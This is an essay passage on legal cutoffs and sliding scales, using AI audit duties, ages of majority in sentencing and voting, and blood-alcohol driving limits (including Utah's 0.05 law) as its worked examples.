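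The cost of tiers is that they multiply the lines. Suppose a legislature scores AI systems from 0 to 100, and wants the developer at the top to spend $120,000 a year on audits and the developer at the bottom to spend nothing. With four tiers, developers might pay nothing below 25, $40,000 from 25, $80,000 from 50 and $120,000 from 75. (The figures are invented.)

| Schedule | Lines | Jump at each line | Sum of the jumps |
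|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 1 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Four tiers | 3 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Thirteen tiers | 12 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| A new rate at every point | 100 | $1,200 | $120,000 |

The jumps always add up to $120,000, the difference between the two ends. With four tiers, the legislature has to defend 25, 50 and 75 separately, and a reason for starting audits at 25 doesn't explain why they should cost more at 75. Developers can also save money by shaving a point off the score at any of the three cutoffs. And a developer at 50 can still ask why one point should cost her $40,000, so four tiers may not satisfy premise 2. The autonomy levels in some AI proposals are also tiers, and are open to the same question.

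A *rebuttable presumption* keeps the cutoff but lets people show that a particular case is an exception. Under a traditional common-law rule, courts presume that a missing person is dead if those who would expect to hear from him have heard nothing for seven years, unless there is evidence that he is alive. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that models trained with more than a certain amount of compute have high-impact capabilities. A presumption reduces over-inclusion, since a developer whose system is harmless can prove it. But proof costs money, which favours firms with good lawyers, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. A presumption also doesn't cover dangerous systems that fall below the cutoff.

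A *safe harbour* guarantees that people who meet certain conditions will not be liable. In 1995 the US Congress created one that protects companies from certain private lawsuits over their published forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings. An investor who sues a company that left out the warnings still has to prove that the company is liable.

A safe harbour removes the sudden liability at a cutoff while still giving cautious people certainty. It also protects some people who met its conditions but still did harm, and it leaves everyone outside it with a vague standard. The *Introduction* (2021) to an issue of Theoretical Inquiries in Law on legal discontinuity reports that Saul Levmore wants to go further for corporate disclosures. He thinks companies withhold useful information because they fear liability for mistakes, and he would shield them from liability for errors in anything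 they had no duty to disclose.

*Individual assessment* replaces the cutoff with an official who considers everything relevant, so nobody suffers merely because a rule fits her badly. But the result can then depend on who decides. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (Eisenberg, 2021) discusses *People v. Du*, in which a Korean-American shopkeeper shot Latasha Harlins, a 15-year-old Black girl, in the back of the head. The shopkeeper thought Harlins was stealing a bottle of orange juice, but the police found that she had not tried to steal anything.

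The jury convicted Soon Ja Du of voluntary manslaughter. The judge thought Du's reaction "understandable" after recent robberies and suspended the prison sentence, giving her five years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $500 fine. The sentence outraged many Black residents of Los Angeles and became a rallying cry in the riots of 1992. The judge may have honestly tried to weigh the circumstances, but without a fixed rule she had little to cite when people suspected that the sentence would have been different for another defendant or another victim.

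A *discretionary band* limits this kind of judgment to cases near the line. Overlapping prison terms have this effect. US federal law allows up to eight years for involuntary manslaughter and any term up to life for second-degree murder. A judge could in principle give a reckless driver six years after either verdict, so a jury's mistake near the line need not matter much. Kolber doubts that judges fully undo such mistakes, because a murder verdict may itself lead them to sentence more harshly. A band also has cutoffs at its own edges. If the regulator examines systems from 45 to 75 minutes, the developer at 45 has to pay for a lengthy investigation that the developer at 44 avoids.

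### Duties and punishments that resist division

Eisenberg accepts that smooth criminal laws would be better, but she doubts that lawmakers can achieve them. Fines and prison terms look easy to adjust because money and time divide into very small amounts, but the difference between prison and no prison can't be divided this way. Studies she cites link even a short detention before trial to worse outcomes later in the case, although this correlation doesn't show that the detention caused them. Kolber agrees, noting that going from no nights in prison to one is a much bigger step than going from 999 to 1,000.

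Rhode Island has tried to put prison and home confinement on a single scale. Eligible people can choose to serve twice as long at home with electronic monitoring instead of going to prison, and Eisenberg reports that all of them have done so since the programme began in 1989. She takes this as a sign that a sentence's length can be traded against its intensity. It also suggests that two days at home are not equivalent to one in prison, since nobody has chosen prison.

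A criminal record is another consequence that hardly comes in degrees. A drug user and a violent attacker may receive very different sentences, but both can become "felons" who face many of the same barriers to jobs and housing. Adjusting their prison terms doesn't make this part of the punishment any more gradual. The problem is harder to notice because American courts often classify such restrictions as regulation rather than punishment.

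Eisenberg also shows that people can disagree about the input. Homicide law has a middle tier between justified self-defence and murder, for killings that were wrong but understandable. Traditionally, a man who killed on finding his wife with a lover could qualify if he acted before his anger cooled. A woman who killed her abusive husband in his sleep usually could not, because she had waited, though some courts have since become more receptive to such women. The middle tier allowed an outcome between acquittal and a murder conviction for the husband, but courts had to judge whose reactions were understandable, and they did so from a man's point of view.

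For an agency-based duty, the corresponding dispute is over what the score should measure. A sliding scale makes that dispute harder to avoid because it needs a score for every system, while a cutoff only requires officials to know which side each system is on. If Katz and Sandroni are right that cases in the middle can't be ranked, the regulator has no ranking by which to scale the duty in those cases.

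Scoring also costs money. With a cutoff at 50, a regulator can save careful measurement for systems near the line and doesn't need to know whether a calculator scores 1 or 3. Under a sliding scale, each point affects the outcome. Kolber grants that smooth laws will often be more expensive to apply, and that fixed penalties may give clearer notice and leave less room for racial bias. He thinks avoiding inaccurate punishment sometimes justifies these drawbacks.

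The benefits can be modest, too. In an American civil case, a defendant usually pays full damages if the jury is more than 50 per cent confident in the claim, and nothing otherwise. Mark Spottswood simulated a rule under which damages rise with the jury's confidence. The *Introduction* reports that this rule did slightly better than the usual one if the aim is to encourage settlements. Julie Roin, writing in the same issue about where taxpayers count as resident, concludes that removing the distortions caused by sharp lines would create new distortions.

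Some duties can't be halved. A developer either registers a system or doesn't. Even when a right can be halved, a jump remains, since a citizen who got half a vote at 17 would gain the other half all at once at 18. But lawmakers sometimes treat a consequence as indivisible out of habit. Talia Fisher's *Half the Guilt* (2021) explores criminal verdicts that come in degrees. American tax law makes charitable donations either fully deductible or not deductible at all, and Eric Kades proposes that they should usually be deductible in part.

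### Whether morality is smooth

Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, examines the reasoning behind proposals like Kolber's, which is that the law should often be continuous because morality usually is and the law should usually track morality. Segev accepts that the conclusion follows from the two premises but has doubts about both of them.

Most people think the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one is important, even when the facts differ only slightly. For example, it is wrong to use slightly too much force in self-defence, even though slightly less would have been permissible. On this view, morality may require a large difference in legal treatment, and a principle like premise 2 would fail for acts on either side of the line between right and wrong.

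Segev rejects the common view, at least for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He thinks an act with slightly worse results than another is simply slightly worse, with no further fact about whether it crosses a line into being wrong. He admits that his position is radical and unpopular. On other theories, some moral factors seem discontinuous, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die.

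A continuous scale is probably easier to defend for audit duties than for prison sentences. Audits are meant to prevent damage, and a developer who has to pay for one need not have done anything wrong. If a little more autonomy brings a little more expected damage, the common view about right and wrong is no reason to increase the duty suddenly.

Segev's doubt about the other assumption applies more widely. Kolber tends to present smooth laws as more just and bumpy ones as more practical, but Segev argues that the same moral reasons support both. A law that matches punishment closely to blame spares some offenders undeserved suffering. A cruder law may also spare victims undeserved suffering, by preventing more accidents or freeing money to protect other people. The right speed depends on the driver, the car, the road and the weather, but a numerical limit may still be the best way to prevent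 unjustified harm.

He concludes that nobody has evidence that the law should usually be smoother, and that it is just as likely to be too smooth already. This is a fair criticism of a general programme of smoothing, but it has less force against particular proposals with obvious benefits and few drawbacks. For example, American courts generally give convicted people no credit for time spent confined at home before trial, and Kolber suggests taking one day off the sentence for every ten days of confinement. That would add almost no work for the courts and give officials little new discretion.

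### Where a sharp cutoff works better

Kolber's example of a good bumpy rule is that officers can make an arrest without a warrant if they have good grounds to suspect a felony. The Supreme Court relied on this old rule in *United States v. Watson* (1976) to uphold a postal inspector's warrantless arrest of a man for possessing stolen mail. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that "felony" now covers far more crimes than it did when the rule developed. Kolber agrees that the Court should have considered the seriousness of the crime and not just the label. But he finds it hard to think of a better line for police officers, who need a rule they can apply easily.

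A sharp cutoff is safer when the consequence is all-or-nothing and the decision must be made quickly. An officer can't obtain half a warrant, for example, and may have no time to place the crime on a scale of seriousness. In such cases a sliding scale is unavailable and individual assessment is likely to go badly. A cutoff is also safer where officials have shown that they will use discretion against people they dislike, or where the available measurements can separate very different cases but not similar ones.

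Registration of AI systems has some of these features, since it is all-or-nothing and developers need to know in advance whether it applies to them. Regulators can, however, make audits longer or more frequent by degrees. A bill could therefore set a sharp line for registration and have audit costs start near zero at that line and rise beyond it. If the legislature could find a workable score, a developer just past the line would only have to file a form and pay a small fee, so she would have little basis for an objection under premise 2.

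## Ages of majority

People become capable of adult decisions gradually, and some do so years before others. Most countries nevertheless grant most adult rights on a single birthday, the *age of majority*. This is the closest legal parallel to an agency threshold, because it attaches all-or-nothing consequences to a capacity that grows by small steps. Lawyers have argued for decades about how little a person changes on that birthday, so we can see how well such a line withstands this objection.

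### A birthday instead of a test

A state could test each person's maturity instead of setting an age of majority. Several American states similarly required literacy tests for voting, and white officials used them to keep Black citizens off the electoral register until Congress intervened in the 1960s. Checking a birth certificate gives officials much less room for that kind of abuse. It also costs almost nothing, and tutoring cannot change the result.

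Few places use one age for everything, though. A murder case from 2021, the Washington Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Personal Restraint of Kurtis William Monschke*, lists many of the ages in that state's laws, including these:

| Age | What changes in Washington |
|---|---|
| 8 | A child can be guilty of a crime, though the law presumes otherwise until 12 |
| 14 | Treatment for sexually transmitted diseases without a parent's consent |
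| 16 | A driving licence |
| 18 | Voting, wills, binding contracts, and marriage without a parent's consent |
| 21 | Buying alcohol |

Much of this variation reflects the laws' different purposes. Signing a contract requires understanding its terms, whereas buying alcohol requires resisting pressure from friends to drink more. The low age for consenting to treatment for infections probably has more to do with the danger of delay than with confidence in 14-year-olds, since a teenager who had to tell her parents might not see a doctor at all.

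Other differences are harder to explain by capacity. In Massachusetts, people can buy lottery tickets at 18 but must be 21 to gamble in a casino. Eighteen became the usual American age of majority largely because of World War II. According to the lead opinion in *Monschke*, the age was 21 almost everywhere from the country's founding until 1942, when Congress needed more soldiers and lowered the age of conscription to 18. The link between fighting and voting led to a 1971 constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to 18, and the states then changed many of their other laws to match.

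### Reasoning and self-control

Psychologists have found that some capacities reach adult levels years before others. For *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009), Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues tested more than 900 Americans aged 10 to 30. They measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency, taken without pressure, and what they called psychosocial maturity with questions about impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, awareness of risk, thinking ahead and resistance to friends' influence.

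Cognitive scores rose until about 16 and then levelled off. On psychosocial maturity, 16- and 17-year-olds still scored clearly lower than people aged 22 and over, and 18- to 21-year-olds scored lower than people aged 26 and over.

The paper was partly a defence of the American Psychological Association. The association had told the US Supreme Court in an abortion case that adolescents can decide as competently as adults, and later argued in a death penalty case that adolescents are too immature to be executed. Justice Antonin Scalia accused the association of contradicting itself. Steinberg and his colleagues replied that both claims can be true, because a girl considering an abortion usually has time to think and get advice, whereas teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and with other people.

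Icenogle and colleagues (2019) then compared the same two kinds of maturity in more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Colombia and Sweden. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, adolescents matched adults in cognitive ability at about 16 but did not reach psychosocial maturity until their twenties. The researchers concluded that a country can reasonably set a lower age for decisions that depend mostly on reasoning and a higher one where self-control matters more.

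Both studies were cross-sectional, so they compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew up. Questionnaires measure how impulsive people think they are, which may differ from how they behave late at night with friends watching. The results are also averages, so some 15-year-olds may be more cautious than some 28-year-olds. The studies give lawmakers a range of ages for each purpose, but the curves flatten too gradually to favour 16 over 15 and a half.

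### Eighteen and the death penalty

Christopher Simmons was 17 when he planned and carried out the murder of Shirley Crook in Missouri, after assuring two friends that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. He was sentenced to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before age 18.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that juveniles are generally more reckless than adults and more easily influenced by other people, and that their characters are still forming. The Court cited *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence*, in which Steinberg and Scott gave similar grounds for holding juveniles less responsible.

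Missouri argued that jurors could consider a defendant's youth in each case, as they consider everything else in a capital trial. Kennedy replied that a brutal crime would too easily overwhelm the evidence of immaturity. The prosecutor in Simmons's case had even used his age against him, telling the jury: "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" Kennedy also thought that jurors shouldn't have to make a judgment that psychiatrists avoid, since their diagnostic manual barred them from diagnosing antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18. But the psychiatrists' rule is itself an age cutoff, and although it shows that experts distrust their own judgments about teenagers' characters, it doesn't show that 18 is the right place for the line.

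Kennedy admitted that nobody sheds the traits of a juvenile on their 18th birthday, and that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be. But he thought, much as Holmes had, that there had to be a line somewhere, and he chose 18 because society uses it for many other purposes. Of the 38 states with a death penalty, 18 had already excluded people under 18 from it, and the other 12 states had no death penalty.

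The first reason is rather weak. If *Monschke*'s history is right, many of those other laws set the age at 18 because of conscription, which has little to do with who deserves to die. The second is better, since those legislatures were considering the death penalty itself.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called the line "indefensibly arbitrary" in her dissent. She argued that some 17-year-old murderers are more mature than many adults, and that the majority had no evidence that juries couldn't recognize them. But she accepted that the law needs some age line, since she thought there must be an age below which nobody is mature enough for the death penalty. She would have combined a lower line with individual judgment above it.

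### Defendants of 18, 19 and 20

The main American dispute over the line at 18 has since become whether young offenders can be sentenced to life without parole. In 2012 the US Supreme Court barred mandatory life-without-parole sentences for juveniles, who must have a chance to show that their youth calls for a lesser sentence. Several state courts then had to decide whether to extend similar protection to slightly older defendants.

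The petitioners in *Monschke* were 19 and 20 when they committed murder, and Washington law required life without parole for both. In 2021 the state's supreme court ordered new sentencing hearings by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. It held that the mandatory sentence violated the state constitution's ban on cruel punishment, because a judge must be able to consider the youth of defendants like these. The judge can still impose life without parole after considering it. The lead opinion relied on research showing that the brain continues to develop into the early twenties, and cited a decision against a rigid cutoff on intelligence tests.

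The state had argued that any age line is arbitrary, so the court might as well leave the choice to the legislature. The lead opinion answered that differences between individuals are a reason to give judges discretion. In *In the Matter of the Personal Restraint of John H. Schoenhals* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court applied the rule to a man given a mandatory sentence in 1986 for a murder he committed at 20.

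Michigan's supreme court barred mandatory life without parole for young adults in two steps. In *People v. Parks* (2022), it held that the mandatory sentence was "cruel or unusual" under the state constitution for 18-year-olds, because neuroscience showed that they share the relevant traits of juveniles. In *People v. Taylor* (2025), it extended the protection to defendants aged 19 and 20 on similar evidence. As in Washington, a judge may still impose life without parole after considering the defendant's youth.

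Massachusetts went further in the case of Sheldon Mattis, who had turned 18 about eight months before he handed a gun to Nyasani Watt, who was 17, and told him to "go handle that". Watt shot two people, killing one. A jury convicted both Mattis and Watt of first-degree murder. Watt could seek parole after 15 years, but Mattis could never seek it.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Commonwealth vs. Sheldon Mattis* (2024) that life without parole is unconstitutional for anyone who was 18, 19 or 20 at the time of the crime, even if a judge would have chosen it after a hearing. The vote was four to three (GBH, *Mass. High Court Bans Life Without Parole for People Under 21*, 2024). No other state's courts had imposed such a complete ban for this age group, according to Leahy's *"Emerging Adults" Can No Longer Be Sentenced to Life Without Parole* (2024). Mattis, like Watt, became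 eligible for parole after 15 years.

Three experts had testified before a lower court, and the record included a fourth expert's testimony from another case. Prosecutors had called one of the four, and he agreed with the others on several main points. From this evidence a judge made four findings about people aged 18 to 20:

- In emotionally charged situations, they control their impulses about as poorly as 16- and 17-year-olds.
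- They take more risks in pursuit of rewards than people under 18 or over 21.
- They are more susceptible to peer influence than people over 21.
- They have a greater capacity to change than older people.

### Small steps and new evidence

The age line in sentencing seems to be moving in small steps, as a sorites argument would move it. The Supreme Court protected offenders under 16 from execution in 1988 and those under 18 in 2005, and some states have now given 20-year-olds protections first given to juveniles. After the *Mattis* ruling, Mattis's lawyer, Ruth Greenberg, said that 18-year-olds are more like 17-year-olds than like 35-year-olds (The Day, *Massachusetts high court rules younger adults cannot be sentenced to life without parole*).

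That is surely true, but anyone up to 33 is also closer in age to someone a year younger than to someone of 35. If the comparison justified raising the minimum age by a year, repeating it would extend the ban well into middle adulthood (with 35 replaced by a higher age when necessary).

Part of the lead opinion in *Monschke* has the same weakness. The opinion notes that neuroscience shows no meaningful difference between 17- and 18-year-olds as a class. But nobody has found a meaningful difference between 20- and 21-year-olds either, so this point can't explain why the protection should cover 20-year-olds but not 21-year-olds.

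The impulse-control finding in *Mattis* avoids the sorites problem because it compares 18- to 20-year-olds with two fixed groups, people aged 16 and 17 and people aged 21 or 22 and over. A sorites argument compares each case only with its neighbour. If a court compares progressively older defendants with 16-year-olds, the defendants eventually stop resembling them, even though no single birthday makes the difference.

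The finding about risk also makes it harder to arrange people in a series by maturity. If risk-taking peaks at about 19 and then falls, a 19-year-old is less mature than a 15-year-old about risk but more mature in reasoning. An overall maturity score would have to weigh one against the other, as an agency score would have to weigh planning against autonomy.

So the movement in these states rests largely on evidence, and researchers knew much more about 18- to 20-year-olds by 2024 than in 2005. But the evidence applies to some crimes better than others. The *Mattis* experts testified that in calm conditions the brains of people aged 18 to 20 work much more like older adults' brains. One ground for convicting Mattis was deliberate premeditation, and many first-degree murders involve planning. Someone who plans for a few minutes on a street with friends may not be calm, but the findings give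 weaker support for sparing someone who spent weeks preparing a murder alone.

Science alone doesn't explain why the courts stopped before 21, either. Steinberg testified that brain maturation is largely complete between 22 and 25. The Massachusetts court explained that its record and the lower court's findings covered only people aged 18 to 20. State law also supported a line at 21, since Massachusetts already sets that minimum age for alcohol, tobacco and a licence to carry a handgun. Legislatures don't need a court record, and some have extended milder measures to older offenders. The District of Columbia can shorten the sentences of people who were under 25 at the time of the crime, and Wyoming has alternative sentencing for offenders under 30.

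The movement has also stalled outside these states. A federal trial court extended the constitutional protection against mandatory life without parole to an 18-year-old, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2020, as *Washington State Supreme Court Finds Mandatory Life Without Parole Sentences Unconstitutional* (2021) reports. The federal line therefore remains at 18, and whether a 19-year-old has this protection depends on where he committed his crime.

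A middle category would make the jump smaller. Flaherty (2026), in *Between Juveniles and Adults*, considers late adolescence as a separate stage for sentencing. Illinois already has something like it. Since 2024, most people there who would have received life without parole for a crime committed before 21 can ask for a review after 40 years. The difference between a review after 40 years and no review is smaller than the one that separated Watt from Mattis.

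### One patient at a time

British law has sometimes assessed children individually. In the early 1980s, government guidance allowed doctors, in unusual cases, to give contraceptives to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, sued to stop this. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her three to two.

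Under Lord Scarman's test, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Doctors now call this *Gillick competence*. Scarman accepted that fixed ages make the law more certain, but he thought that imposing them on the continuous process of growing up would make this area of law artificial.

The test depends on the treatment, so a 13-year-old may be able to consent to a plaster cast but not to risky surgery. It also works alongside a cutoff. A 1969 Act already let people consent to their own treatment from 16, so doctors need the test only for younger patients.

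Individual assessment suits a clinic better than a murder trial. The doctor has to talk to the child anyway, can explain the treatment again if the child hasn't understood it, and usually has no reason to want the child to fail the assessment. A prosecutor wants the jury to find a 17-year-old mature, and the jury has to judge his state of mind months or years after the crime, right after hearing about the victim.

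Two doctors applying the test can still disagree about the same child, and the courts haven't fully trusted it. In the early 1990s, English judges held that a court could order treatment even if a competent child refused it. A girl who understands her illness well enough to consent to treatment may therefore not be entitled to refuse it.

### Votes at 16

The United Kingdom lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 referendum on independence and then in elections to its own parliament, and Wales later did the same for its parliament. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to lower the age for all British elections. In July 2025 the Labour government announced that it would do so before the next general election, and in 2026 it introduced the Representation of the People Bill to make the change.

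Ministers argued that 16-year-olds can already work and pay tax. Conservatives objected that they can't buy lottery tickets or alcohol, and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the plan an attempt to rig the political system. Hardly any of the debate was about whether 16-year-olds can judge a party's record. A party with a majority proposed to lower the voting age to 16 in one step, not month by month as in a sorites argument.

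An Act of Parliament had recently moved another age limit the opposite way, raising the minimum age for marriage in England and Wales from 16 to 18 in 2023, mainly to protect teenagers from forced marriage. The two changes are compatible, because a 16-year-old whose family pressures her into marriage can suffer for decades, whereas a foolish vote is one among millions.

The maturity studies give some support to votes at 16. Voters have weeks to decide and mark their ballots in private, so the decision depends more on reasoning than on self-control under pressure. Steinberg has argued publicly for the change on these grounds. But the studies tested abilities such as memory and verbal fluency, which are quite different from political judgment. Austria, which adopted a voting age of 16 in 2007, provides more direct evidence. *Voting at 16* (Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger, 2012) found from a survey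 there that people under 18 chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. This is a reason not to fear votes at 16, but it doesn't show whether 15 would be too low.

### The competent 17-year-old

Suppose a 17-year-old follows politics closely and would pass any test that most adults could pass. A voting age of 18 excludes her even though she has the capacity the age is meant to indicate, and it admits a 40-year-old who can't name the prime minister. She can reasonably object that the law treats her as a typical member of her age group rather than as an individual.

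The usual reply is that she will soon be 18. An age line treats people differently at any given time but alike over a whole life, because everyone spends the same years below it and can expect to spend the rest above it. A rule that gave the vote only to men, or only to people with high test scores, would exclude some people permanently. Pollack is unconcerned about an arbitrary voting age partly because of this difference.

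The reply works best for rights that people use repeatedly. Even for voting, it holds only roughly. A British parliament can last five years, so someone who turns 18 the day after a general election might be nearly 23 before she can vote in the next one. Waiting doesn't help if the decision can't be postponed, as with an unwanted pregnancy, or if the country may never repeat it, as with some referendums. It also doesn't help people who die before they reach the required age.

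The reply also answers only one of her two complaints. It shows that she gets no less than other people over a lifetime, but not that excluding her this year is right when she is already competent. To justify that, the law's defenders need the earlier reasons against testing, such as the cost of assessing millions of voters and the risk that officials would abuse the test. These reasons are good for voting, where excluding one person for a year does limited damage, but much weaker in a clinic.

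In criminal law, people lose protection as they grow older. Mattis complained that his punishment was out of proportion to his blame. Having been protected until he turned 18, like everyone else, did not answer that complaint, though it meant he couldn't complain that others had received more protection.

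## Blood-alcohol limits and measurement error

A driver's *blood alcohol concentration* (BAC) is a physical quantity that police can measure within minutes, whereas maturity has no unit and age is only a rough proxy for it. Researchers have also estimated how often drivers crash at each BAC. American law states BAC in grams per 100 millilitres of blood, so a limit of 0.08 means 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres. If good reasons can support a line whose position is arbitrary, they should be easiest to find for blood-alcohol limits.

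### Crash risk at each level

Three large American studies compared drivers who had crashed with drivers who passed similar places at similar times without crashing. If drinkers make up a larger share of the drivers who crashed, drinking is associated with crashing. The size of the difference gives a *relative risk*, which is roughly the risk at a given BAC divided by the risk for a sober driver.

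Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University led the first study, in Grand Rapids, Michigan, from July 1962 to June 1963. To decide where to stop ordinary drivers, his team drew 2,000 cards at random from a file of 27,000 earlier accidents and went to each place at the same hour and on the same day of the week. The team also tried to test everyone in that year's accidents, apart from minor ones reported late, but missed 2,764 of the 9,353 drivers. Allsop (1966), in *Alcohol and Road Accidents*, reviewed the study for Britain's Road Research Laboratory and calculated these relative risks:

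| BAC | Accidents with another driver or a pedestrian | Accidents involving one driver only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.049 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| 0.05–0.079 | 1.21 | 3.94 |
| 0.08–0.109 | 2.19 | 9.04 |
| 0.11 and over | 6.90 | 64.96 |

The 0.92 seems to suggest that a small drink makes people safer. Borkenstein's team thought that either this was true or light drinkers were better drivers for some other reason. Allsop's figures favour the second explanation. He divided the drivers into five groups by how often they said they drank. Within every group, those at 0.01–0.049 had a higher accident rate than the sober ones, by between 6 and 46 per cent. But if we pool the groups, the drivers at 0.01–0.049 have a rate about 6 per cent *lower*. People who drank often had fewer accidents than people who rarely drank, and they made up more of the group with a little alcohol in their blood. (The differences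 within the groups were mostly too small to rule out chance.)

Blomberg and colleagues carried out the second study in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving* (Compton, Blomberg and colleagues, 2002) reports that they sampled 4,919 drivers from 2,871 crashes. A week after each crash, they sampled two drivers at the same place and time, for a total of 10,066. Some drivers fled the scene or refused the test, and adjusting for them made the risk curve steeper. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives the resulting relative risks as about 1.4 at 0.05, just over 4 at 0.10 and more than 20 at 0.15. The risk at 0.08 falls between the first two.

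For the third study, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for road safety, sent teams to crashes in Virginia Beach at all hours for 20 months. They took breath samples from 3,353 drivers who had crashed and 6,868 who had not, and again matched the place, day, time and direction of travel. Compton and Berning (2015), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, report these relative risks, adjusted for age and gender:

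| BAC | Relative risk | Increase over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.06 | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.07 | 3.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.08 | 3.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 | 4.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 5.64 | 0.91 |

Each 0.01 increase in blood alcohol adds a little more risk than the one before, with no jump at 0.05 or 0.08. However, these figures come from a smooth curve fitted to the data, which would hide a jump if there were one. In the raw counts, 18 drivers between 0.05 and 0.08 had crashed and 23 had not, which gives a relative risk of about 1.6 that could be due to chance. Above 0.08, 95 had crashed and 26 had not, which gives about 7.7. The upper group includes people at 0.20 as well as people at 0.09, so this difference doesn't establish a jump at 0.08.

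*A Case-Control Study Estimating Accident Risk for Alcohol, Medicines and Illegal Drugs* reports a "breaking point" at 0.08, where the increase in risk became statistically significant. But that point depends partly on how many drivers the researchers tested. In Grand Rapids, drivers who had crashed were already over-represented at 0.04–0.049, but the excess became significant only at 0.08–0.089. With a larger sample, it might have become significant at a lower level. These studies don't give good evidence of a step in risk at a legal limit, though they can't exclude a small one.

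Estimates of relative crash risk differ quite a lot between studies. For a blood-alcohol level of 0.10, Compton and Berning report 5.64, and they quote 2.66 from one of Blomberg's models, which probably leaves out the adjustment for missing drivers. The estimates also depend on the kind of crash. About two thirds of the Virginia Beach crashes only damaged property, and the researchers couldn't include drivers too drunk to give consent. For fatal crashes, AAAM (2016), an association for automotive medicine, gives a relative risk of 4 to 10 between 0.05 and 0.07.

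### Why limits differ

Norway and Sweden set their limits at 0.02. Australia, France and Italy have limits of 0.05 or lower (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Utah's Tougher DUI Law Cut Deaths, Study Finds*, 2022), and almost every American state has 0.08. These countries could agree on how risk rises with blood alcohol and still set different limits, because the risk curve doesn't determine how much extra risk is worth accepting so that people can drive home after a glass of wine. Road safety groups emphasize that most people in laboratory tests are measurably impaired by 0.05. Restaurants and hotels reply that a limit that low targets responsible drinkers.

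A limit of 0.02 is also easier to follow than one of 0.08, because it in effect requires drivers not to drink at all. Under a 0.08 limit, a driver has to estimate how much she can drink, which depends on her weight, what she has eaten and how fast she drinks.

Some of the limits have historical explanations. Britain adopted 0.08 in 1967, the year after Allsop's review found a statistically significant excess of accidents at that level and above. If the review influenced the choice, the limit depended partly on how many drivers Borkenstein's team managed to stop, because sample size affects which differences are statistically significant. In the United States, Congress voted in 2000 to withhold highway money from states that did not adopt 0.08, and all of them had adopted it by 2004.

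Many places also set a lower limit for young drivers. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk*, a reanalysis of the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data, found that alcohol and youth together raise crash risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Even a perfectly measured BAC is therefore an imperfect proxy for danger, and the lower limit for young drivers partly corrects for this.

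The evidence supports a limit anywhere from perhaps 0.02 to 0.08 and rules out 0.30. Because the risk rises smoothly through that range, a limit that is off by 0.005 should do little harm, as in the error-cost model. The difference between 0.05 and 0.08 is large enough to be worth debating, and governments still disagree about it. In 2013 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged every American state to adopt 0.05. By the end of 2025 only Utah had done so, although legislators in several other states, including Washington and Hawaii, had introduced bills. Scotland moved from 0.08 to 0.05 in 2014, and in January 2026 the British government began consulting on the same change for England and Wales.

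### Utah's move to 0.05

Utah passed its law in 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018. Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC per se law*, carried out the official evaluation for NHTSA, which compared 2016, the last full year before the law passed, with 2019. WEIS Radio reported the main results:

| | Utah, 2016 | Utah, 2019 | Change in Utah's rate | Change in the rest of the US |
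|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 259 | 225 | −19.8% | −5.6% |
| Deaths | 281 | 248 | −18.3% | −5.9% |

(The rates fell faster than the counts because people in Utah drove more miles in 2019.)

The predicted side effects did not appear. Police made 8,828 arrests for impaired driving in 2016 and 8,512 in 2019, according to NHTSA. In a survey, more than 22 per cent of drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging a sober ride home. The NTSB (2022) took the evaluation as confirming its advice that lower limits save lives.

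But the law probably can't account for the whole fall. If Utah's death rate had dropped only as fast as the rest of the country's, about 286 people would have died there in 2019, 38 more than did. AAA's *Impaired Driving Campaign State Briefs Utah* (2025) reports 59 deaths from impaired driving in the state in 2023. If the number was similar in 2019, the law would have had to prevent about two in five such deaths, a very large effect for a 0.03 change in the limit. The figures in the table cover all fatal crashes, including those in which nobody had been drinking.

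The apparent effect of Utah's law also depends on which states it is compared with. Insurance Journal's *Fewer Crashes After Utah Sets Nation's Strictest DUI Law, Study Shows* (2022) reported that the American Beverage Institute, a restaurant trade group, accused NHTSA of cherry-picking. The group said that alcohol-related deaths had also fallen in more than thirty other states since 2016, and that three small states had done better than Utah while keeping the 0.08 limit. It has an obvious interest in people drinking at restaurants, but its point is fair. The other states vary a lot around their average, and one state's results can change a good deal by chance over two years. Utah is also unusual, with state-run liquor shops and a large Mormon population that mostly doesn't drink, so another state might get a different result.

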